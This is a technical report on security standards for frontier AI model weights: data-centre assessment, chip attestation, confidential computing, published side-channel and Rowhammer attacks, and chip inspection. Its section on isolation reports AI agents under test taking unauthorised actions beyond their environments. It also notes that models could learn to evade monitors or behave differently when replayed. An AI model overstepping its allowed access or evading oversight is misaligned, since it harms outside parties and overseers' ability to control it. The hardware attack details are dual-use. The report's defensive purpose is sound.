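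These estimates are rough. If five experts put the price of the bribery route at €1 million, €2 million, €5 million, €20 million and €100 million, the median is €5 million and the mean is almost €26 million. The report should list all five estimates and the experts' reasons for them.

### Attackers that nobody can hire

No test can directly show that a site would withstand an attack by a leading state, so an assessor has to rely on indirect evidence. Ten testers working for six weeks put in 60 person-weeks. The 1,000 experts in the SL5 draft's threat model would put in 156,000 over three years, or 2,600 times as much. A larger test budget would narrow that gap, but testers can't lawfully threaten an employee's family or tamper with chips in a supplier's factory. They also don't know which software flaws a foreign agency is keeping secret.

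A state could repeat any attack that works for a red team, but if the red team fails, that shows only that a successful attack would take more effort than the team made. Expert estimates can extend the result to stronger attackers, but RAND's experts disagreed most about those attackers. Having the experts predict the red team's results beforehand, then scoring their predictions, could help show whose judgement deserves weight.

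Comparing a data centre with classified facilities draws on governments' long experience of foreign spies. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues borrow the building rules for those facilities, but they make the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority, so the company would be approving its own building. They also say the rules may need updating for AI data centres, so compliance is weaker evidence of security for a training cluster than for a room where people read secret documents.

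Machines can also check some controls continuously. NIST describes the Security Content Automation Protocol, a set of standard formats for automatically collecting configuration settings and the state of protective measures. If someone opens a firewall the day after a yearly inspection, it could stay open for a year, whereas an hourly check would find it within an hour. But an intruder who controls a server may be able to make it report false settings, so the evidence should come from separate equipment or from chips that can sign a statement of what software they are running.

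### What outsiders know about the companies

Outsiders learn about AI companies' security from the companies' own statements, from people who work with them and from incidents. This evidence is enough to set rough limits on companies' security levels, but not to rate them. At the low end, Thiergart says some developers keep model weights on laptops, which falls short of SL2. At the high end, Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that commercial AI accelerators still lacked protections that the SL5 draft requires. For example, manufacturers don't claim that the chips withstand physical attacks. A company relying on those chips could not have met the draft, and the SL5 Task Force itself is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

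The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that some companies have made voluntary security commitments, but that their approaches are inconsistent. A commitment to reach a security level doesn't show that the company has reached it, so a company that claims a level should have to say which sites and models the claim covers, who checked it and when.

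Assessment methods for particular security levels may make such claims easier to compare. The programme for a July 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), lists a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on applying a British government assessment framework to an AI supercomputer.

### Isolation on paper and in practice

In 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly reached systems outside their test environments. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The author counts over 80 cases, but he includes some from outside those disclosures, and he sells security services.

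Anthropic's cases show that a network can differ from the written plan. According to the same article, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Trying to open an outside web page from one of the machines would have revealed the connection in a minute. Reading the test plan would not have revealed it, and interviews might not have either if both teams believed the machines were offline.

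These incidents suggest that detection can take far longer than three days, although they were not thefts of weights and the test environments may have had weaker protection than the weights do. TechRadar reports that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. In that time, a thief sending data at 10 Mbit/s could take 7.8 terabytes, nearly four copies of the two-terabyte model. A standard should time notification separately from detection. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. A bill in the US Senate would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

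### What to verify before restarting

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document tells operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Operators should test their controls with both people and AI systems, it says, but use AI systems only where one that exceeded the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

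National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practice on recovery. Before agents run again, the operator should:

1. rebuild the model weights, surrounding software and tool settings from verified copies;
2. fix or report any flaws that the agent exploited;
3. confirm that the monitors, logs, permission limits, shutdown mechanism and list of permitted outside addresses all work;
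4. verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions;
5. record the decision to restart and the remaining risk it accepts.

Recovery from an incident during training should also avoid reinforcing the model's behaviour or making it harder to detect. For instance, if a developer penalises a model only when a monitor catches it, the model might learn to evade the monitor.

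An AI system may act differently in the replay, a problem that participants raised at a NIST workshop, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The operator should therefore feed the recorded actions to the new controls instead of asking the model to repeat them. The operator should then try variations, because controls tuned to one recording may miss a slightly different attack.

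The workshop is also relevant to measuring containment. Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to other tools and services, so containment time should be measured until the operator has stopped every copy of the agent and revoked every credential it could use. According to MeriTalk, participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, which is a reason to use automatic shutdown. NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response but has set no deadline.

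The definition of a "control incident" used by NIST, NSA and CISA covers significant actions that nobody instructed. It excludes the actions of an agent hijacked by prompt injection, because the agencies treat those as instructed. This makes sense for studying how models behave by themselves. A data-centre standard that borrowed the definition would leave out an agent that an outsider had tricked into sending out the model's weights, so the standard needs to cover both uninstructed actions and hijacked agents.

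### Publishing the results

A public certificate helps buyers compare suppliers and puts pressure on companies with weak security, but it may also show a thief which company to attack. Publishing details of a site's security is more dangerous, because an attacker who knows that the site takes three days to notice a theft can plan to finish sooner. Yet a capable state may find the weaknesses anyway, so complete secrecy mostly protects the company from scrutiny by its customers.

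It is sensible to publish the security level, the sites and models covered, the assessor, and the audit and expiry dates, but keep test results and unrepaired weaknesses confidential. The company should register each audit before it begins. Otherwise, it could hide failed audits and publish only the first one it passes. The confidential report is worth stealing because it describes the best ways in, so the assessor has to protect it about as well as the operator protects the model weights.

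Legal privilege could also keep an assessor from seeing the findings of an incident investigation. National Law Review suggests that companies run these investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, to preserve privilege, which makes sense for a company expecting lawsuits. A standard can require companies to keep a separate factual record of the timeline, logs and repairs, which the assessor may always see.

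Mitch and colleagues studied seven American compliance regimes, including ones for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, and set out four approaches for AI:

| Approach | How others check the company | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law binding developers of high-risk models | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests | High | High |
| Approval to supply the federal government | Outside audits, vulnerability scans | Medium | Medium |
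| Certification by an industry body | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, public register | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Government penetration tests for companies that want them | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They consider the binding law the best protection against states, but also the most expensive option for companies. Their industry scheme would publish the names of certified companies, and both the scheme and the law would make non-compliance public.

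Government testers can probably imitate a foreign intelligence service better than anyone else available, because some of them do similar work and may know of attacks that contractors don't. This makes government testing hard to replace when a company claims that its data centre can withstand an attack by a state. But a company may hesitate to invite an agency in, because an agency that finds a flaw in widely used software may want to keep it secret for its own operations, leaving the company exposed to anyone else who finds it. The testing agreement should therefore require the agency to tell the company about every flaw it used, and forbid it from copying weights or using what it learns for any other purpose.

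## What a hardware security standard for AI chips has to require

An intruder who takes over a server can usually read everything in its memory, including a model's weights, and can make the server report that nothing is wrong. A hardware security standard should require that the weights stay protected even then. The protection has to be in the accelerator, out of reach of the host (the server's main processor and the software that runs on it).

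### The functions a standard must name

All the other protections depend on the root of trust, the hardware part that everyone has to assume works correctly. It holds the chip's keys and checks the first software the chip runs. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) notes that a root of trust in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware, but the maker can't easily patch it. A standard should therefore require this part to be small and simple.

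| Function | What the chip does | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Proves which chip it is, using a secret key | Counterfeits and software imitations |
| Verified start-up | Checks the signature on all firmware before running it | Malicious firmware that survives a reinstallation |
| Attestation | Signs a report of the software it is running | A hijacked server that reports false settings |
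| Isolated, encrypted memory | Blocks the host from reading data in use | Intruders and dishonest administrators |
| Encrypted links | Encrypts data on its way to other chips | Someone who taps the connections |
| Signed code only | Rejects programs without an approved signature | Programs written to copy out the weights |
| Tamper detection | Detects physical interference and erases its keys | An attacker with tools and access to the chip |
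| Safe update and key revocation | Rejects retired firmware and withdrawn keys | Known flaws and stolen signing keys |

Verified start-up needs only the maker's public key to check signatures. Anyone may read this key, but nobody must be able to overwrite it. Attestation needs a private key to sign the chip's reports, and this key must stay secret because anyone who extracts it can forge them.

A valid signature shows who made the firmware, but a version with a known flaw can also have a valid signature. The update function therefore has to retire old versions. One common method uses fuses in the chip as a counter. The maker blows one fuse for each retirement, and the chip rejects any version numbered below the count. A chip with 64 fuses could retire one version a month for just over five years, so the standard should require enough fuses for the chip's service life. The accelerator rules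 in the draft SL5 Standard require signed firmware but don't mention retiring old versions, so a drafter who borrows them should add that requirement.

### One attestation exchange

Suppose a developer rents accelerators in someone else's data centre. It has sent encrypted model weights there and will release the decryption key only to a chip that runs approved firmware. A verifier, a program the developer trusts, checks the chip in six steps. The standard has to settle some details at each step, or one vendor's verifier won't work with another vendor's chip.

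1. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip has to include this number in its report, so an attacker can't replay a report from last week, when the firmware was still sound. The standard must fix the length of the number. At 32 bits, an attacker who had recorded reports for a million different numbers would have about a 90% chance of being able to answer at least one of the next 10,000 challenges. At 256 bits, the chance is negligible.

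2. The chip measures its software. As each component loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the component, and adds it to a running value: new value = hash(old value, component's hash). The standard must fix the hash function, the list of components and their order, because the same components in another order give a different result. The list should include settings. NVIDIA's H100 chip, for example, has a debugging mode that appears in its attestation reports, and a verifier that checked only the firmware would overlook it.

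3. The chip signs the random number and the measurements, using a private key fixed at manufacture or a key derived from one. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses such a key into each GPU (its type of accelerator) and never exposes it to software. The standard must fix the signature algorithm and the exact layout of the signed message.

4. The verifier checks the certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. One of the maker's intermediate keys signs the chip's certificate, and the maker's root key, which the verifier already trusts, signs the certificate of the intermediate key. The standard must fix the certificate format and say how the verifier learns that the maker has revoked a certificate. An isolated network needs its own copy of the revocation list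 and a rule for how old the copy may be.

5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, a signed list of the measurements that approved firmware should produce. The standard must fix the format of the list, who may sign it, and how soon the signer has to remove a version with a known flaw.

6. If everything matches, the developer releases the decryption key, encrypted so that only the protected environment can read it. To make this possible, the signed report has to include a public key that the protected environment has just generated. Otherwise, a hijacked host could forward a genuine report and substitute its own public key, and the developer would send it the decryption key. The standard must fix where the report carries the public key.

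In NVIDIA's version of the exchange, a verification service checks the GPU's report and one from the server's processor. The decryption key then goes to a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer running on that processor.

NVIDIA says the exchange is typically a one-time event at start-up. If an attacker hijacked the software on the second day of a 60-day training run, the hijacked software could keep the key for the other 58 days. Repeating the exchange would help only if the chip took new measurements of its running software, because the hijack wouldn't change the start-up measurements. The draft SL5 Standard requires continuous attestation with tamper-evident logs, but a drafter will find few standards to build on, since only one of the 84 in Ruiloba Portilla's review covers the protection of running software.

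### Existing specifications

Drafters can take much of the detail from existing documents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has published an attestation architecture in RFC 9334. DMTF, an industry group that standardises the management of computer systems, maintains SPDM, a protocol that components use to authenticate each other. The Trusted Computing Group, another industry body, developed DICE, a method of giving devices identities. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. NIST Special Publication 800-193 covers firmware resilience.

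| Building block | What it covers | What a standard still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9334 | The roles in attestation, the information they exchange and ways to keep it fresh | Message formats and algorithms |
| SPDM | Messages for requesting certificates and signed measurements, and for opening an encrypted session | Which measurements are acceptable |
| DICE | Deriving keys from a built-in secret and the firmware's measurement, so that altered firmware gets different keys | How to send and judge the evidence |
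| Caliptra | A root of trust, with published source code, that makers can build into their chips | Protection for the rest of the chip |
| SP 800-193 | Protecting firmware, detecting corruption and recovering from it | Protection for data in use |

These specifications can be used together. A chip could contain Caliptra, derive its keys by DICE, and answer challenges over SPDM, and a drafter could describe the exchange in the terms of RFC 9334. But two products that follow all of them may still fail to work together, because the specifications leave choices open. One chip might report a separate measurement for each firmware component while another reports a single combined value, and a verifier written for one wouldn't work with the other. A standard therefore needs a profile, a list that selects one option wherever the specifications allow several.

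Ruiloba Portilla's review of 84 standards from 19 organisations found no universal attestation protocol for protected environments, and only 12 of the standards applied to GPUs. These counts are rough because AI tools did much of the searching and sorting, although a person checked the output. Ruiloba Portilla also reports that no standard specifically governs the secure channel between a protected processor and GPU memory. But *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes one, TDISP, which extends a processor's protected environment to devices such as GPUs. A companion specification, IDE, encrypts the link.

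TDISP works only if the processor and the GPU both support it, and any switch between them has to pass the encrypted traffic through. Without TDISP, NVIDIA's chips use bounce buffers. The sender encrypts the data and puts it in unprotected memory, and the receiver copies it into protected memory and decrypts it. Bounce buffers work on more machines, but the extra copying and encryption take time.

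A clause that tests both security and compatibility might read as follows, with invented figures:

> (1) This requirement applies to accelerator A with firmware release 5.2. (2) The owner of encrypted weights shall be able to restrict the decryption key to accelerators running approved firmware, (3) even if an attacker controls the host. (4) The measure is the number of exchanges with the wrong outcome. (5) An outside laboratory shall use another vendor's verifier and run 20 exchanges for each of seven cases: a correct request, a replayed report, altered firmware, retired firmware, debugging switched on, a revoked certificate, and a public key substituted by the host. (6) The accelerator passes if the owner's system releases the key in all 20 correct exchanges and in none of the other 120. (7) The laboratory shall keep every message and the software versions for five years.

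### How current chips compare with the SL5 draft

Confidential computing means processing data in a hardware-isolated environment designed to stop the machine's operator from reading it. The draft SL5 Standard requires a strict form of it, in which the accelerator controls its own isolation. Data arrives encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data. It encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. Nobody can override this from the host, even with full administrator rights.

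NVIDIA's Blackwell chips need a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, features that isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the server. Thiergart and colleagues object that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on this processor. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's product could therefore expose model weights on NVIDIA's chip. Researchers have broken hardware protections before.

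Another gap is that commercial threat models exclude physical attack. The draft SL5 Standard requires tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and the accelerator's memory as well as the root of trust. A chip might respond to tampering by erasing its sensitive data, but the draft leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation's risk assessment. A hardware security standard should therefore specify the tools and time an attacker is assumed to have.

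Protection for the links between chips has improved faster. For Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, NVIDIA offered a protected mode for groups of eight GPUs but did not encrypt NVLink, the connection between them. NVIDIA says it left out encryption to improve performance. Blackwell's B200 and B300 servers can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs, but NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) listed only single-GPU modes for Blackwell. A chip may support a feature before its software does, so a certificate should name the software release as well as the chip.

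The newest platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every bus across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat, which calls it the first product to extend confidential computing to a whole rack. NVIDIA says the rack's network cards verify their firmware, support attestation and can encrypt traffic between GPUs. A separate control processor isolates management functions from customers' work, independently of the host's software. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform is in production and lists eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

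Vera Rubin closes much of the gap in protecting links, and its encrypted buses should hinder anyone who taps the wiring. But its protected environment spans the CPUs and GPUs, so it still appears to rely on a protected CPU, whereas the SL5 draft requires an accelerator that can protect itself. Bus encryption also doesn't protect the computing cores, where the data has to be unencrypted.

The draft's requirement for signed code is harder to meet than it looks, because it covers every program that runs on the accelerator, down to single mathematical operations, and also has to prevent composition attacks, in which a hijacked host combines harmless operations to get data out. For example, one approved operation might copy numbers between parts of memory, and another might send the contents of an output area to the host. The host could use the first to copy weights into the output area and the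 second to retrieve them, even though both operations have valid signatures.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to have firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't trust the host's processor at all. The second is to merge many operations into one large program and verify that it leaks nothing, either by itself or in combination with others. This doesn't need the chip maker's help but makes the developer's software more complicated. Their draft leaves open whether either approach can work for training and interpretability research, where people constantly try new code.

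Suitable chips may also not be available in time, because a software update can't add missing circuits. A phased standard could require available functions now, such as signed firmware and attestation, and set a later date for accelerator-controlled isolation and tamper protection.

### What confidential computing costs

NVIDIA tested an open language model with 397 billion parameters on a B300 server, with confidential computing on and off. NVIDIA's headline claim is that performance stays at "up to 98%" of normal. Across 14 combinations of input length and number of simultaneous requests, turning confidential computing on reduced throughput, the amount of text generated per second, by 1.0% to 7.5%. The reduction was more than 2% in 12 of the 14.

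The loss averaged 4.9% for inputs of 1,024 tokens and 2.8% for inputs of 8,192 tokens. NVIDIA explains that every piece of work sent to the GPU has a fixed security overhead, so small pieces are slowed proportionally more. To produce the same amount of text, an operator would need 81 extra GPUs for every 1,000 at the worst result and ten at the best. Buying them would be a modest expense for protecting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

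These figures come from the vendor, which had tuned the software for confidential computing. The company says it also measured the delay before the first word of an answer, but its table omits the result. The test didn't cover training, in which GPUs exchange far more data. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-unencrypted performance" for a whole rack. A standard should require vendors to publish results for fixed training and inference tasks, including the worst case, and let an outside laboratory repeat the tests.

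Confidential computing has drawbacks that throughput figures don't measure. NVIDIA warns that some features of CUDA, its programming system, don't work with confidential computing, so developers may have to rewrite code that uses them. Because of a fault in older versions of QEMU, a common program for running virtual machines, the server needs twice as much memory as the virtual machines can use. On H100 chips, confidential mode switches off the performance counters because they could leak information, which makes slow programs harder to diagnose. Operators might turn the protection off to get these features back, so the verifier should refuse to release keys to a chip whose protection is off.

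### Who has to be trusted

Guo and Tomlinson explain that in a shared data centre, users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator wants protection from malicious workloads. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how confidential computing separates these parties' privileges so that the company providing the computing power can't read the model or the data.

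The model owner has to trust the chip maker instead. NVIDIA designs the chip, fuses a key into it, signs its firmware and runs a service that checks the chip's attestation reports. An intruder who controlled all of these steps, or a government that forced the company to cooperate, could approve malicious firmware and certify it as genuine.

Relying on the chip maker is still reasonable for a developer that rents capacity from many data centres. The maker could hide a back door in the chip under any arrangement, and one well-known company is easier to scrutinise than thousands of administrators at dozens of sites. On Blackwell, though, the developer also has to trust the processor's maker, Intel or AMD.

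A company that owns its data centre still needs attestation to protect against intruders and its own employees, but it may prefer to run the verifier and approve firmware itself. Caliptra supports this by letting the chip's owner add a signature to the maker's, so that neither can change the root of trust's firmware alone. A standard should give every buyer this option, because otherwise a maker's stolen signing key could compromise all its customers at once.

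Others, such as a government using foreign chips in a foreign data centre, don't want to trust either the maker or the operator. The case for open designs is strongest for them, because outside experts can look for flaws and back doors without relying on the maker's word. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls NVIDIA's confidential computing proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it worked, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

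Requiring an open root of trust while letting the rest of the accelerator stay proprietary seems a fair compromise, and Caliptra shows that competing makers can share an open root of trust. Makers can object that publishing a design also helps attackers, and that a flaw in finished hardware may be impossible to patch. This objection is weak for the root of trust, since a leading state can take a chip apart or steal the plans anyway. It is stronger for the rest of the accelerator, where publication would also reveal trade secrets.

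An open design doesn't prove that the factory built the published chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that anyone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection, so their draft requires makers to guard against tampering from design onwards. Buyers must also test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. Sampling mainly helps find faults that all the chips share. If an attacker had altered ten chips in a delivery of 10,000, a buyer who tested 300 at random would miss all ten about 74% of the time.

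## Testing the hardware security of AI chips

A chip can have every security function a standard lists and still leak its keys, for instance through tiny changes in its power consumption. Buyers therefore need evidence that the functions withstand attack. The long-established certification schemes FIPS 140 and Common Criteria provide some of this evidence for products such as encryption devices and bank cards, but AI chips are much larger and more complicated.

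### What the two certificates mean

FIPS 140-3 is the current US government standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and encrypt or sign data. The maker defines the module's boundary, an accredited laboratory tests what is inside it, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issue the certificate. The standard has four security levels.

| Level | Physical protection of a hardware module |
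|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A hard coating or strong enclosure, and erasure of keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any side, erasure of keys, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

The higher levels also have stricter rules on other matters, such as who can operate the module. A module's overall level is the lowest it reaches in any area.

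Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between SL5 sites. The scheme suits these devices because each is a separate box with one job. An accelerator's maker, however, might draw the boundary around the root of trust alone, leaving the model weights in the accelerator's memory outside it. The maker could still truthfully advertise that the accelerator "contains a Level 3 module", so a standard has to specify which parts the boundary must enclose.

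Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) can cover any IT product. The maker writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the operating environment it needs. A laboratory checks the product against this document and tries to break its security. The best-known result is the evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7, which mostly reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. The vulnerability analysis is a better guide to how well the product resists attack.

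In the general scoring method, each possible attack gets points for the time it takes, the attacker's skill, knowledge of the design, access to the product, and equipment. For example, a hypothetical attack that needs up to a month (4 points), an expert (6), only public information (0), specialised equipment (4) and easy access to the chip (1) scores 15, in the "moderate" band. If the chip were in a guarded building and access were difficult (10), the attack would score 24, in the "high" band. If access stayed easy but someone published a ready-made version that a proficient non-expert (3) could carry out within a week (1), the score would fall to 9, in the "basic" band, even though the chip hadn't changed. Laboratories use a separate table for smart cards and similar chips, so a standard should name the table as well as the band.

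A security target can also leave out the attack that matters most to the buyer. If it assumes the chip will stay in a guarded room, the laboratory has no reason to test attacks that attach probes to the memory, and the certificate remains valid even if such an attack succeeds.

Both schemes are well suited to an accelerator's root of trust, key storage and encryption circuits. A certificate covers the computing cores, the memory, the links between chips or the driver software only if the boundary or the security target includes them.

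### Measuring leakage

Power consumption and timing are among the signals from which attackers can infer secret data, as *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) explains. To look for this leakage, a tester runs the same operation thousands of times. Half the runs use one fixed input and the other half use random inputs, in a shuffled order. Each run produces a trace, which is a series of power measurements or a single running time. If the signal doesn't depend on the data, both groups should have the same average at every point. The tester compares them with a t-test:

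> t = difference in means / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces in them. Under the usual rule, the device fails if the absolute value of t exceeds 4.5 at any point. ISO/IEC 17825 describes leakage tests for cryptographic modules.

If the means of the two groups differ by 0.05 and both standard deviations are 1, then with 10,000 traces per group, t is 0.05 / √(2/10,000), or about 3.5, and the device passes. With 40,000 traces per group, t is about 7.1 and the same device fails. A standard must therefore fix the number of traces. It must also specify the measuring equipment, because a noisier probe that doubled the standard deviations would reduce t from 7.1 to about 3.5, and the device would pass again.

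These are average results, and chance typically moves t by about 1 in either direction. With 10,000 traces per group, this device would fail about one test in six. The tester would need about 30,000 traces per group for it to fail 95% of the time.

A device with no leakage can fail the test by chance, especially if the traces are long. At any one point, it exceeds the limit only about seven times in a million, but if a trace had 100,000 independent points, at least one would exceed it about half the time. The standard can require a second test with new traces, and fail the device only if the same point exceeds the limit again.

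Failing the test shows that the signal depends on the data, not that anyone can extract a key. A chip can still leak if it passes, because two groups of measurements can have the same average but a different spread. The test works better on a root of trust signing a message than on an accelerator multiplying matrices, where thousands of circuits are active at once. It would not have found the weakness in server processors' memory encryption that was behind the best-known attacks of 2025.

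### Attacks on the memory bus

Attacks on Intel and AMD processors matter here because NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips rely on those processors for confidential computing. The first three attacks in the table use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The last two run as ordinary programs.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Result | Vendor's response |
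|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | A server with DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 | Steals Intel attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | A server's motherboard | Under €50 | Reads and changes protected memory | Intel: out of scope, but a newer memory mode helps |
| TEE.fail (2025) | A server with DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Forges attestation reports | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
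| GPUHammer (2025) | A program on a shared GPU | No special equipment | Ruins a model's accuracy | NVIDIA: switch on error correction |
| GPUThor (2026) | A program on a GPU | No special equipment | Crashes the GPU or takes over the server | NVIDIA: combine error correction with isolation |

The low costs undermine the argument that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out such attacks. Keysight (2025) puts the interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment of this kind, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

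WireTap and TEE.fail only watch the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. The processors use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated data without decrypting it. Chuang and colleagues used this to steal the key used to authenticate an Intel processor's attestation reports. While signing, the processor uses a secret number to choose which values to look up in a small table. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every table entry and matched each lookup to an entry. If a table has 16 entries, each lookup reveals 4 bits, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number, from which an attacker can calculate the key.

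The researchers could use the stolen key to forge attestation reports for machines that had no protection. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation report as their own and passed NVIDIA's check while running the work unprotected. The processor they took the key from had a fully trusted, up-to-date status, so accepting only updated machines would not have stopped them.

The Battering RAM attack makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can use one address to reach data protected under the other. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed it, and KU Leuven says it works despite the fixes Intel and AMD made after a similar attack in 2024.

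In response to the first two attacks, Intel said that it had already excluded attacks requiring physical access from this protection in a 2021 publication. It took the same position on DDR5 systems in its October 2025 announcement, *TEE.fail*. This argument is reasonable for a company that guards its own servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also points out that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, because someone has to install the interposer.

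But guards at one data centre can't stop an attacker from buying a similar server, extracting its key at home and using that key to impersonate a protected machine. The verifier therefore needs a list of the individual processors in guarded buildings, and should reject reports from any others. Chuang and colleagues say several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or location checks.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs no physical access. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then used flaws in the fuse controller to read a secret seed. The chip derives its attestation keys for different firmware versions from this seed, so anyone who has it could forge a signed report that the chip is running the latest firmware. A laboratory that checked only the certificate chain and the signature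 would accept that report.

### Bit flips in graphics memory

In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that electrical charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips their bits. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrates this on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The attack caused only eight flips in the four memory banks tested, but one in the right place was enough to ruin a model.

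The most damaging flips hit the top bit of the exponent in a 16-bit model weight. Changing this bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One image classifier's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. Flips in less significant bits made almost no difference. A robustness test on the undamaged model would not have predicted this failure, because the attacker changes the model instead of its input.

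This attack works only if the attacker and victim share a GPU with error correction switched off. NVIDIA's confidential computing prevents this form of the attack by assigning whole GPUs to one customer. Error correction stores extra bits with each block of data and uses them to repair one flipped bit or detect two. On the A6000, it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, so an operator might leave it off.

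NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence, but researchers bypassed it in about a year. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, accessed the rows next to their target more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in protection. On an A5000 with error correction off, they produced about 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer on the A6000.

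With error correction on, the researchers caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. The researchers also caused three bits to flip at once, which the error correction wrongly "repaired", and showed how to use such errors to gain full control of the server. Preparation took about four days, and the final stage, which gave them access to any part of the GPU's memory, took under two minutes.

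The attack produced no bit flips on the tested GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the type that leading AI data centres mostly use. GPUThor therefore doesn't show that a large training cluster is vulnerable, though it is strong evidence against relying on error correction alone. The lack of flips doesn't prove these GPUs safe either, because the researchers designed their access patterns around the older cards' defences.

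The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates NVIDIA's security notice to 21 August 2026 and the release of the attack code to 15 November. Under Common Criteria scoring, published code can lower an attack's score. NVIDIA now advises using error correction together with isolation, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA*.

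Operators often learn of new flaws from the public CVE catalogue, but GPUThor had no CVE number when OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, warned its members about it. Intel didn't plan to request one for WireTap or Battering RAM. A standard should therefore require chip makers to notify customers of any published attack that defeats a protection they advertise, including attacks they consider out of scope.

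### Inspecting delivered chips

Laboratories usually test chips that the maker supplies, so the buyer also has to check that the delivered chips match the tested ones. Thiergart and colleagues call for counterfeit detection, physical inspection and tamper detection. A buyer can compare every chip's serial number, seals and markings with the shipping records and request an attestation report from each chip. X-ray images and measurements of power use at start-up can reveal more. Taking a chip apart layer by layer reveals the most but destroys the chip.

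The number of chips to examine depends on how rare the fakes are. If 5% of a large delivery is counterfeit, a random sample of 59 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one fake. If only 0.1% is counterfeit, the buyer would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance, which is too many to dissect. A sensible standard would require quick checks on every chip and dissection of a few that the buyer picks after delivery. If the supplier picked them, it could keep altered chips out of the sample.

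Inspectors also need a trustworthy reference to compare chips against. If a factory made the same malicious change to every chip, two delivered chips would look identical. Comparing a chip with the maker's design files could reveal the change, but the maker may not want to share them. A contract could let an outside laboratory make the comparison and report only the differences.

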